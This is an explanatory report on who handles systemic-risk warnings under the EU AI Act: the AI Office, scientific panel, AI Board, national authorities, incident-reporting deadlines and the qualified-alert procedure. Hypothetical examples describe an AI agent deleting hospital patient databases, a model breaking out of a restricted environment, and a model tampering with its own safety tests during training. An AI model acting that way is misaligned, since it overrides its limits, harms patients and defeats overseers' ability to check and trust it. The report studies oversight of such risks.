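# Who acts on a systemic-risk warning under the EU AI Act

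## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models and the bodies that apply them

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most of its articles deal with particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. Chapter V, a shorter part, covers the large models on which companies build many different products, and it puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees the models, while authorities in the 27 member states oversee most of the products. Who has to act on a warning therefore depends first on whether it concerns a model or a product.

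### Models and systems

Under the Act, a model is a component of an AI system. Training produces the model, which is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission cites recital 97, under which a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

Suppose a software firm in Milan licenses a language model from OpenAI and builds a tool around it that ranks job applications. OpenAI is then the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the Milan firm is the provider of an AI system. CV-sorting software for recruitment is one of the high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, so the firm falls under the Act's strictest requirements for lawful systems. If the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the problem belongs to the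 Italian authority. If the model underneath turns out to be able to guide a novice through an attack on a power grid, every other product that uses the model may carry the same danger, and the matter belongs to the Commission. (A bias that starts in the model and surfaces in the tool straddles the line.)

Article 3 of the amended Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Such a model can do many distinct tasks competently, and other companies can integrate it into their own products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

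Supervision is probably split this way because an AI system with a fixed purpose resembles the products that national inspectors already check. The Act defines a market surveillance authority by reference to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's existing law on product checks. The Italian authority also knows Italian employers and works in their language. These advantages help little with a general-purpose model, because a small number of companies supply the same model everywhere at once, and testing it takes specialists whom 27 governments would otherwise have to recruit separately. Under Article 64, the Commission builds up that expertise for the whole Union. The Commission gave a similar reason for its November 2025 proposal to centralise supervision further, saying that developers faced too fragmented a set of regulators.

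Marcelin calls the result a hybrid model and reports researchers' criticism that national enforcement still dominates the Act as a whole, so the same rule may be enforced more strictly in one country than in another. The amended Article 75 reduces that risk a little, since the Commission now also supervises most systems whose provider made the underlying model, such as an AI laboratory's own chatbot.

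### What counts as a systemic risk

The heaviest duties in Chapter V apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which Article 3 defines by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a flaw that weak and strong models share would not qualify, however harmful. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach or through negative effects on areas such as health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

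The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a warning can be valid before anyone is harmed. The definition sets no numerical threshold for deaths, losses or people affected, so deciding whether an impact is significant requires judgement. For models, the Commission makes that decision.

The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" roughly as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. This standard rises as models improve. A model that is among the most advanced one year can be ordinary two years later without changing, and its capabilities then no longer count as high-impact.

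The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists five examples of harm: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, humans losing control of a model, offensive cyber operations, manipulation that harms people, and dangers to fundamental rights. The August 2026 statement mentions AI acting outside human control as a risk that had recently drawn public attention.

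### How a model enters the category

A definition this open is hard to apply to a given model, so lawmakers added a numerical threshold. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The count is cumulative, so splitting the training into stages does not lower it.

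Compute is only a proxy for capability, so a model below the compute threshold still belongs in the systemic-risk category if other evidence, such as benchmark results, shows that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can change the threshold as training methods and hardware improve.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, which can be well before the training run ends. The provider may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite its capabilities. The burden of proof is on the provider. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model counts as one with systemic risk.

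The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, the formal warning that its scientific panel can send. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, which include how autonomously the model works, what tools it can use and how many users it has. The Commission can designate models that fall below the compute threshold but have an equivalent impact, as well as models whose providers failed to notify it. A provider that disagrees must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new, detailed and objective reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

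It is not entirely clear how far the Act covers unreleased models. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 3 excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping at that stage. Yet the duty to notify can arise during training, and the provider's risk assessment must cover risks that stem from development. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models narrows the exclusion further by counting internal use as placing a model on the market if the internal process is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. On that reading, the Act covers an unreleased model that runs a laboratory's European customer service, but probably not one that only the research team uses. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, so this reading could be challenged.

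### What the provider must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU also needs an authorised representative inside it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these requirements unless the model presents systemic risk.

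Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

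A provider needs no licence or other permission to release a model, and it runs the required evaluations itself. Until European standards exist, it can show compliance by following the 2025 Code of Practice. A provider that does not follow the Code must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission therefore depends heavily on what providers tell it, which is much of why warnings from other sources matter.

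### The bodies

Four bodies have a part in handling a warning. Only the AI Office and the national authorities can give a company an order.

| Body | Who sits on it | Who appoints them | Can it bind anyone? | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | The Commission | Yes, model providers and some system providers, through Commission decisions | The Commission; the EU's Court of Justice can review its decisions |
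| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | The Commission | No | Nobody may instruct it; the Commission selects its members |
| AI Board | One representative per member state | Each member state | No | Each member answers to a national government |
| Market surveillance authorities | National officials | Each member state | Yes, companies whose AI systems are on its market | National law and courts |

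The AI Office is legally a function of the Commission, not a separate agency. Under Article 3, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. Early plans for the Act gave the two distinct roles, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2024), and the Commission eventually set up the Office by renaming and reorganising a directorate that already dealt with AI and digital industry. Because the Office is part of the Commission, its orders carry the Commission's full authority, but it has no separate legal power to issue an order that the Commission does not want.

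The scientific panel is meant to supply the independence that the Office lacks. Its members must be independent of any AI provider, must publish a declaration of interests, and may neither seek nor take instructions. According to the European Commission's page about the panel, members serve renewable 24-month terms, no more than three may be nationals of any one country, and most come from universities. People from outside the EU can serve, and the list includes Americans and Canadians, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The panel is not fully separate from the Office, because Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whom the Office appointed as its Lead Scientific Adviser, was still on the Commission's list of panel members in November 2026. National authorities can also call on the panel's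 experts, possibly for a fee.

The AI Board represents the governments of the member states. Under *Article 65* of the AI Act, each member state names one representative for a three-year term, renewable once, and one of the representatives chairs the Board. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, attends as an observer. The AI Office attends without a vote but provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda, so the Board relies on the body it advises for much of its daily work. The Board can issue opinions and recommendations, including opinions on qualified alerts, but the Commission can decide otherwise.

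Market surveillance authorities are the oldest type of body involved, but the least fully set up for the AI Act. They can demand documents, evaluate systems, impose fines and take a product off their national market. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to designate its authorities and a single point of contact. Marcelin notes that in March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points covered eight of the 27 member states. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the market surveillance authority for AI systems that EU institutions themselves use.

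The Commission also appoints people from industry, civil society and academia to an Advisory Forum, which gives technical advice to the Board and the Commission.

### When the rules apply

The duties on model providers and the chapter that establishes the governing bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market by that date into compliance. Fines on model providers did not start then, as the amended Article 113 in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows, and the Commission had no enforcement powers over these companies for the first year. It spent that year in technical talks with them about how they assess and reduce risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

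The Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. These include demanding information, ordering a model's withdrawal and fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

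The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of technical standards, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, insisted on fixed dates. According to Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

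The high-risk requirements for recruitment tools like the Milan firm's start to apply in December 2027. Until then, the Italian authority can enforce the Act's bans against the tool, and its transparency rules where they apply, but not the high-risk requirements. If the firm lawfully puts the tool on the market before that date and makes no significant change to its design, it can keep selling the tool afterwards without meeting those requirements.

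## How a report of danger reaches an authority

The Commission and the national authorities mostly learn of a danger from someone outside government. Besides the scientific panel's qualified alert, the AI Act has six routes for such reports. Two are for model providers, one is for providers of high-risk systems, and the other three are for business customers, members of the public and people inside the companies. The routes differ considerably in how quickly the sender must report and whether anyone has to reply.

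### Reports from model providers

The first report usually comes before anything has gone wrong. It is a notice, due within two weeks, that a model meets or will meet the condition for systemic risk. The provider must include the information that proves this, but need not describe any particular danger. If the provider argues that its model should be exempt from the category, the European Commission's text of Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer.

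Actual harm falls under the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. It requires reports to national authorities only "as appropriate" and does not oblige the AI Office to reply.

Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition refers to AI systems, so a model provider has to trace the harm through the product that used its model.

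The Code of Practice defines "undue delay" in days. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives a company that has signed the Code two days to report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), ten days for a death, and 15 for the remaining harms. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model played a part, which may be well after the incident, but a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duty to report.

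The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and anything the company thinks the authorities should do. A root-cause analysis can follow later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The deadlines have an exception for "exceptional circumstances", and the only deadline for a company that has not signed the Code is "without undue delay".

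The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives providers some leeway. For example, the Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's list of harms does not mention them, and the Code's own glossary says that the Act's definitions prevail. If thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet used them, the provider could therefore argue that no serious incident has happened. Commentators already disagree about the report that OpenAI filed in 2026. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable, while Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thinks the Act may not have required a report.

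### Reports on high-risk systems

A company that sells a high-risk AI system usually reports to national authorities. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 73* requires it to tell the market surveillance authority of each member state where a serious incident occurred. The company must report within two days if the incident irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states), within ten days if someone dies, and within 15 days otherwise. The deadline runs from the day the company, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If time is short, the company can send an incomplete report first.

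Article 73 also places more duties on the recipient of a report than Article 55 does. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. It must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident breaches fundamental-rights law, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights.

For medical devices, and for many systems whose providers already report under equivalent EU rules, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives the example of banks, which already report major IT failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A bank would still have to report a discriminatory loan system separately under the AI Act.

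The Omnibus also redirected companies' reports to the AI Office where the Office supervises the high-risk system, for instance because one company made both the system and its model. The amended Article 75, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), then requires the Office to inform the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American laboratory has its representative in Dublin and its product injures people in Warsaw, the Office must inform the Irish authority, but nothing in that paragraph requires it to inform the Polish one.

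It is less clear when Article 73 takes practical effect. The Omnibus postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk but left Article 73 off the list of delayed provisions, so the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as its start date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* reads the Omnibus as bringing the duty forward to that date for AI in certain regulated products.

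That may be formally correct, but the duty probably binds almost nobody before December 2027. It falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. The amended Article 111 supports this reading because it exempts systems already on the market when those rules start. A court could still interpret the duty differently.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

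A business that builds on someone else's model may notice trouble before the model's provider does. Under Article 89(2), it can complain to the European Commission that the provider has broken its duties under Articles 53 to 55. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the business to identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give enough information for officials to assess the complaint. The Commission says it will examine what it receives and tell the sender if the matter falls outside its remit, but it gives no date for either. A small firm whose only product runs on the model may hesitate to put its name on a complaint against its supplier.

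Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain, but only about AI systems, not models. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* takes complaints about the systems that the AI Office supervises and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The Office may refer a complaint to a national authority if the complainant consents. A university researcher who discovers that a model helps users to make a weapon cannot formally complain about its provider unless the researcher also builds a product on the model. The researcher can still publish the finding or take it to a member of the scientific panel.

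People inside the companies can report anonymously. When the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter finished their work in July 2025, they urged the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. The Office launched one that November. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports in any EU language from people with a professional connection to a model provider, or to the provider of a system that the Office supervises. Officials can question anonymous sources through a secure inbox.

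Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use the tool, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The sender receives confirmation within seven working days and should learn within 14 whether the Office is competent to handle the report. Neither complaint page gives such deadlines.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act against retaliation since 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). The directive probably helps an engineer in Paris more than one in San Francisco, whose employer answers mainly to American courts.

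### Cybersecurity and data protection law

The AI Act's reporting duties add to those in other EU laws. NIS2, a 2022 directive on the cybersecurity of essential services, covers hospitals, power companies and transport companies. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. These go to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another cybersecurity authority.

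The Cyber Resilience Act sets a similar timetable for manufacturers of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report severe security incidents, and flaws that attackers are already exploiting, through a single platform to a national CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation that controls personal data 72 hours to report a breach to its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Losing patient records counts as a breach, just as leaking them does. (In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the 72 hours to 96 and collecting several kinds of report through one entry point. The deadlines given here are those in the laws as adopted.)

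The definitions in these laws only partly overlap with the AI Act's. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats such an incident as serious under the AI Act only if an AI system caused the disruption and the disruption is irreversible. Its examples of irreversible damage include patient data that nobody can restore and a power substation that takes years to replace. A company that cannot tell within two days whether the damage is permanent should still send an initial report.

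| Route | Sender | Recipient | Deadline | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold notice (Article 52) | Model provider | Commission | Two weeks | Reject weak arguments against classification; no date |
| Serious incident involving a model (Article 55) | Provider of a systemic-risk model | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | No reply or action required by Article 55 |
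| Serious incident involving a high-risk system (Article 73) | System provider | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 2, 10 or 15 days | Take measures within seven days; notify the Commission immediately |
| The same, for a system under the AI Office (Article 75) | System provider | AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Take measures within seven days; inform the authority in the provider's or its representative's country |
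| Complaint about a model (Article 89) | Company building on the model | Commission | None | Examine it; no date |
| Complaint about a system (Article 85) | Anyone | AI Office or national authority, depending on the system | None | AI Office says if it is outside its remit; no date |
| Whistleblower report | Person working with a provider | AI Office | None | Confirm receipt in 7 working days; state competence in 14 |
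| NIS2 | Operator of an essential service | National CSIRT or cybersecurity authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | Give a first reply, within 24 hours where possible |
| Cyber Resilience Act (severe incident) | Manufacturer | National CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | CSIRT informs its counterparts where the product is on sale |
| GDPR | Organisation controlling the data | Data protection authority | 72 hours | No dated reply |

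### One incident at two hospitals

Suppose a health group owns a hospital in Spain and another in Portugal, each run by a separate company. Both hospitals use an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to rank emergency patients by urgency and maintain their records. A Dutch firm built the agent on a model from an American provider that has signed the Code. One night the agent deletes both hospitals' patient databases. Nobody dies, but doctors cancel operations for a week and engineers never recover some of the records. Assume the agent counts as high-risk but not as a medical device, and that the firm released it in 2028, when Article 73 clearly applies.

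The American provider must report to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model caused the deletion. The Dutch firm must report to both the Spanish and Portuguese market surveillance authorities, also within two days. If the failure counts as a severe security incident under the Cyber Resilience Act, the firm must also report it within 24 hours through the joint platform, which sends the report to the Dutch CSIRT and ENISA. Each hospital must warn its national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours and its data protection authority within 72 hours.

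In total, four senders make eight first reports to nine recipients. The Code and the two cybersecurity laws would normally lead to seven follow-up reports. If the same thing happened in December 2026, the two reports under Article 73 would probably not be required. That would leave six first reports, and no national AI authority would have a clear right to receive one.

Some of the nine recipients must share what they receive, but no single rule requires all eight reports to reach one authority. The two market surveillance authorities must notify the Commission, which should therefore hear of the incident three times. Under NIS2, the cybersecurity authorities inform other affected member states and ENISA where appropriate. They must also tell the data protection authorities if they find a security failing that may involve a breach of personal data. Article 55 does not require the AI Office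 to pass the American provider's report to the authorities in Madrid or Lisbon, and neither NIS2 nor the GDPR names the AI Office as a recipient.

The reporting duties would change if the backups worked and both hospitals restored every record within five days. The disruption would then be reversible, so neither the American provider nor the Dutch firm would clearly owe a report under the AI Act unless a patient came to serious harm or the incident caused one of the other listed harms. Under the draft guidance, the Dutch firm should still send an initial report if the outcome was uncertain on the second day. The hospitals would still owe their four reports, and the report under the Cyber Resilience Act might still be due. All five go to cybersecurity and data protection authorities, which may have no reason to ask which model the agent ran on.

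### What can fall through

The company with the most to lose from a report decides whether its model was involved, whether the harm was serious and whether the damage is permanent. In the hospital case, the American provider may have seen only ordinary-looking commands. The Code's reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's role, so a provider that does not look very hard can stay within it for weeks. To counter this, the Code instructs signatories to check police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell customers how to report problems. It also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. For high-risk systems, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act as vague about what makes an incident serious and questions how authorities could assess that threshold uniformly.

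The phrase "as appropriate" also lets the provider decide which national authorities to notify, if any. The American company could reasonably write to the Spanish, Portuguese or Dutch authority, or to none of them. In March 2026, most member states were missing from the Commission's list of contact points.

Near misses are harder still, because the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm. If a technician had stopped the agent after it gained access to the databases but before it deleted anything, there would have been no serious incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose reporting framework the Commission tries to follow, would call the event a "hazard". The Code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not, yet its rules on incident reports include near misses only as supporting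 data in a report about a real incident. The event might still appear later in the provider's regular risk assessment. It could be reported sooner under NIS2, which covers incidents that are merely capable of causing severe disruption, but that report would go to a cybersecurity authority.

Early warnings of this kind are the most useful for systemic risk, because the aim is to act before the harm. A rule that made companies report every odd action by an agent would overwhelm a small office with reports, and one goal of the draft guidance is to filter out reports that need no action. A narrower duty, limited to cases where a model got past a safeguard and only luck or a human prevented serious harm, would probably produce far fewer reports and still cover the technician's case.

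Keeping several reporting channels is safer than relying on one, although a single channel would be simpler and a hospital in a crisis would surely prefer to fill in one form. The hospitals do not need the American provider's agreement to report, and they have less reason than it does to play down the model's role. If the AI Office ignored the incident, the Spanish and Portuguese authorities would still have to act within seven days on the reports they received. If each of the four senders independently had a 30% chance of staying silent, all four would stay silent less than 1% of the time (0.3^4 = 0.0081). The true figure would be higher because all four may misread the deletion as an ordinary software fault, but it would still be lower than for a single sender.

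This protection is much weaker when a model is dangerous but has not yet hurt anyone. The threshold notice, the complaint from a company building on the model and the whistleblower's report all go to the Commission, and in practice to the AI Office. If the Office does nothing, the other authorities may never hear of the problem. The whistleblower can still go public, and the Whistleblower Directive protects people who do so after an authority has failed to take appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.

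## How the scientific panel issues a qualified alert

An outsider who cannot file a complaint about a model, such as the university researcher, can still get a formal warning to the AI Office by persuading the scientific panel to send a qualified alert. Article 90 of the AI Act gives the panel this power. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) established the panel and sets out the procedure.

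### The grounds for an alert

Article 90 of the AI Act allows the scientific panel to issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for being classified as a systemic-risk model.

The Act defines neither "concrete" nor "identifiable". The words presumably rule out general worries, such as a paper's argument that future models could escape human control. A repeatable test in which a particular model breaks out of a restricted environment would probably qualify. "At Union level" rules out purely local risks, but this limit is unlikely to exclude much, because a model that one hospital uses today may be in hundreds of products next year.

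The classification ground matters most when a provider has not notified the Commission of a new model. For example, a company might not have done so but have said publicly that it trained the model for 90 days on 10,000 chips. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is 10^4 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 3 × 10^25 operations. Even half that figure would exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25. The panel would have reason to suspect that the model belongs in the systemic-risk category without having seen any internal documents.

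An alert must give reasons, describe the facts, name a contact point at the provider and include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information its members have gathered themselves. The contact point could be hard to identify for an open model whose makers publish under a pseudonym. The panel does not have to show that the provider has broken the law, estimate how likely the harm is or propose a remedy.

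The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because the danger ground covers any general-purpose model but the list of what an alert must contain refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk". A company with a smaller model might argue that the panel cannot send an alert about it. That argument would probably fail, because the classification ground exists for models that nobody has yet classified as having systemic risk.

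### Evidence the panel can gather itself

Panel members can start preparing an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask. They can draw on academic papers, companies' safety reports and press coverage of incidents. They can also test a model on the market as any other customer could. For example, a member could give a model 50 differently worded requests for help with sabotaging a water plant. If it gives usable help in 12 of them, anyone with an account can check that result.

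The panel can also hold hearings with companies, researchers and other outsiders. At least three members have to ask for one, and the chair may then ask the secretariat to organise it. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. A hearing therefore suits questions about a type of risk better than suspicions about one company, which would learn early that the panel was looking at it.

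### Evidence only the Commission can demand

The panel cannot order a provider to hand over documents or information, so Recital 163 of the Act calls for a mechanism through which the panel can ask the Commission to demand them. Article 91(3) provides that mechanism, and the Implementing Regulation makes it fairly hard to use.

The request must come from a rapporteur, the panel member who leads a piece of work, with authorisation from at least one third of the panel, or 20 members. It must show that the work cannot go ahead without the material and that the panel is asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to send to the provider. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons, and the Regulation provides no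 appeal.

When panel members start an alert on their own initiative, only an appointed rapporteur can submit the request, and the Commission decides whether to appoint one. (One article of the Regulation gives the appointment to the Commission and another gives it to the panel's secretariat, but Commission staff run the secretariat.) The Regulation does not oblige the Commission to make the appointment, so twenty members could support a request that nobody is entitled to submit. The Commission would look bad if it blocked an alert this way, and it may never try.

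Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may read the requested documents, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them solely for the stated purpose and explain how the group will keep them confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

This arrangement is arguably circular. An alert must give reasons, but the best evidence may be in a provider's internal test results, which only the Commission can demand. The AI Office could therefore prevent an unwelcome alert by refusing the panel's request for documents.

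The panel can issue an alert without having read the provider's internal documents, because Article 90 requires only a "reason to suspect". The panel does not need proof, since any investigation that follows is meant to find it. Once the Commission has an alert, it can demand those documents under its own powers. In the water-plant example, 12 successes in 50 attempts should be more than enough to justify an alert.

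This reply is convincing for models that outsiders can test, but much less so for models that a company uses only internally or dangers that show up only in the company's own records. Suppose a model repeatedly tampered with its safety tests during training, and the company fixed the visible symptoms before release. Outsiders testing the finished product might find nothing wrong. An employee could report the tampering, but the official whistleblower tool sends reports to the AI Office, and the Implementing Regulation does not require the Office to share them with the panel. In these cases the circularity is real, and the panel depends on the Commission's goodwill or on someone talking to a member directly.

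### The vote

An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 of 60. The majority is counted from all members, not from votes cast, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If only 40 members take part, more than three quarters of them (31) must vote in favour.

The panel's rules of procedure could soften this. They must cover voting, including by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless members object before a deadline. The Regulation does not specify whether the panel may use this method for alerts, but if the panel did, absent members would help an alert pass. The secretariat proposes the rules and must agree to them before the panel adopts them. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, so it has a say in how the panel votes on warnings to the Office.

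The Commission's October 2024 draft set a higher threshold, a qualified majority, which the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) called unnecessarily high. The Institute argued that a mistaken alert does limited damage because an alert does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk category, while a deadlocked panel could miss a danger in a fast-moving market. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) lists voting thresholds among the changes from the draft. If the qualified majority had been two thirds, an alert would have needed 40 votes, and 21 busy or doubtful members could have blocked it by not answering, compared with 30 under the final rule.

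The limit on who can read confidential documents makes some alerts harder to pass. If the case for an alert rests on a company's internal files, only a rapporteur and two contributors will have read them, so at least 28 of the 31 votes must come from members who have not. The three can presumably explain their conclusions, but confidentiality rules restrict how much of the evidence they can show. An alert that rests on public tests will probably pass more easily, because sceptical members can repeat the tests themselves.

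### What the AI Office must do with an alert

The panel sends the alert through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide. The interface must also allow alerts to be corrected, changed, withdrawn and closed. Withdrawal is useful because an alarming test result may later turn out to be a mistake in the test.

The Office then has two weeks to evaluate the alert and decide whether to close it or launch one or more of the measures in Articles 91 to 93, which range from demanding information to restricting a model. If it launches a measure, it must first inform the AI Board, and the secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission.

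The Office has two weeks to decide from the day it receives a complete alert. It can ask for more information at any time before it decides. The alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives, and the two weeks start again. If the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the decision is due by 15 March. If the Office asks a question on 12 March and the panel answers on 2 April, the deadline moves to 16 April. The Regulation sets no limit on the number of questions and no penalty for a late decision.

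The wording also fits the classification ground badly. The natural response to an alert that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category is for the Commission to designate the model, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists designation as a possible result. But designation falls under Article 52, and the Implementing Regulation's list of measures does not include that article. Read literally, the Regulation would have the Office close an alert even if the Commission agreed with it and designated the model immediately. In practice the Office would probably ask the provider for information first, which avoids the problem.

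When the Office closes an alert, the Implementing Regulation does not require it to explain the decision to the panel, inform the Board or publish anything. Yet the Office must give reasons when it turns down a request for documents, and must regularly report to the Board on those requests. This difference is odd, because deciding not to investigate a possible danger seems at least as important as turning down a request for documents.

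The Future of Life Institute had asked for the secretariat to publish alerts without identifying the model or the company, and for the AI Office to publish a summary of each decision. The final Regulation includes neither proposal. It requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential business information and similar material, but does not require it to publish alerts.

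There is a decent case for keeping a new alert secret, since it may describe a method of misuse that still works and could damage a company before anyone has checked the claim. Leaving out the company's name would not help much if only one model on the market had the capability. These reasons weaken once the Office has decided, and they hardly apply to a short statement that the Office received and closed an alert.

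### Discretion on both sides

Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect a danger, and the Commission may use its powers once it receives one, but neither is required to. The Implementing Regulation requires the Office to evaluate the alert and make a decision, but does not specify what that decision must be. Most of the panel could therefore be worried about a model without anyone being obliged to investigate it.

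Recital 163 suggests firmer obligations. It describes alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", and can be read to mean that the panel should send one whenever it has reason to suspect a danger. In EU law, however, a recital helps courts to interpret an article but cannot override it. A company or campaign group would have trouble forcing the Commission to investigate, because Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

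The panel's discretion is fairly easy to defend. If the AI Office is already investigating a model, an alert may add only paperwork. Members may also want to spend another week repeating a test, or to protect a source whom the alert's details would identify.

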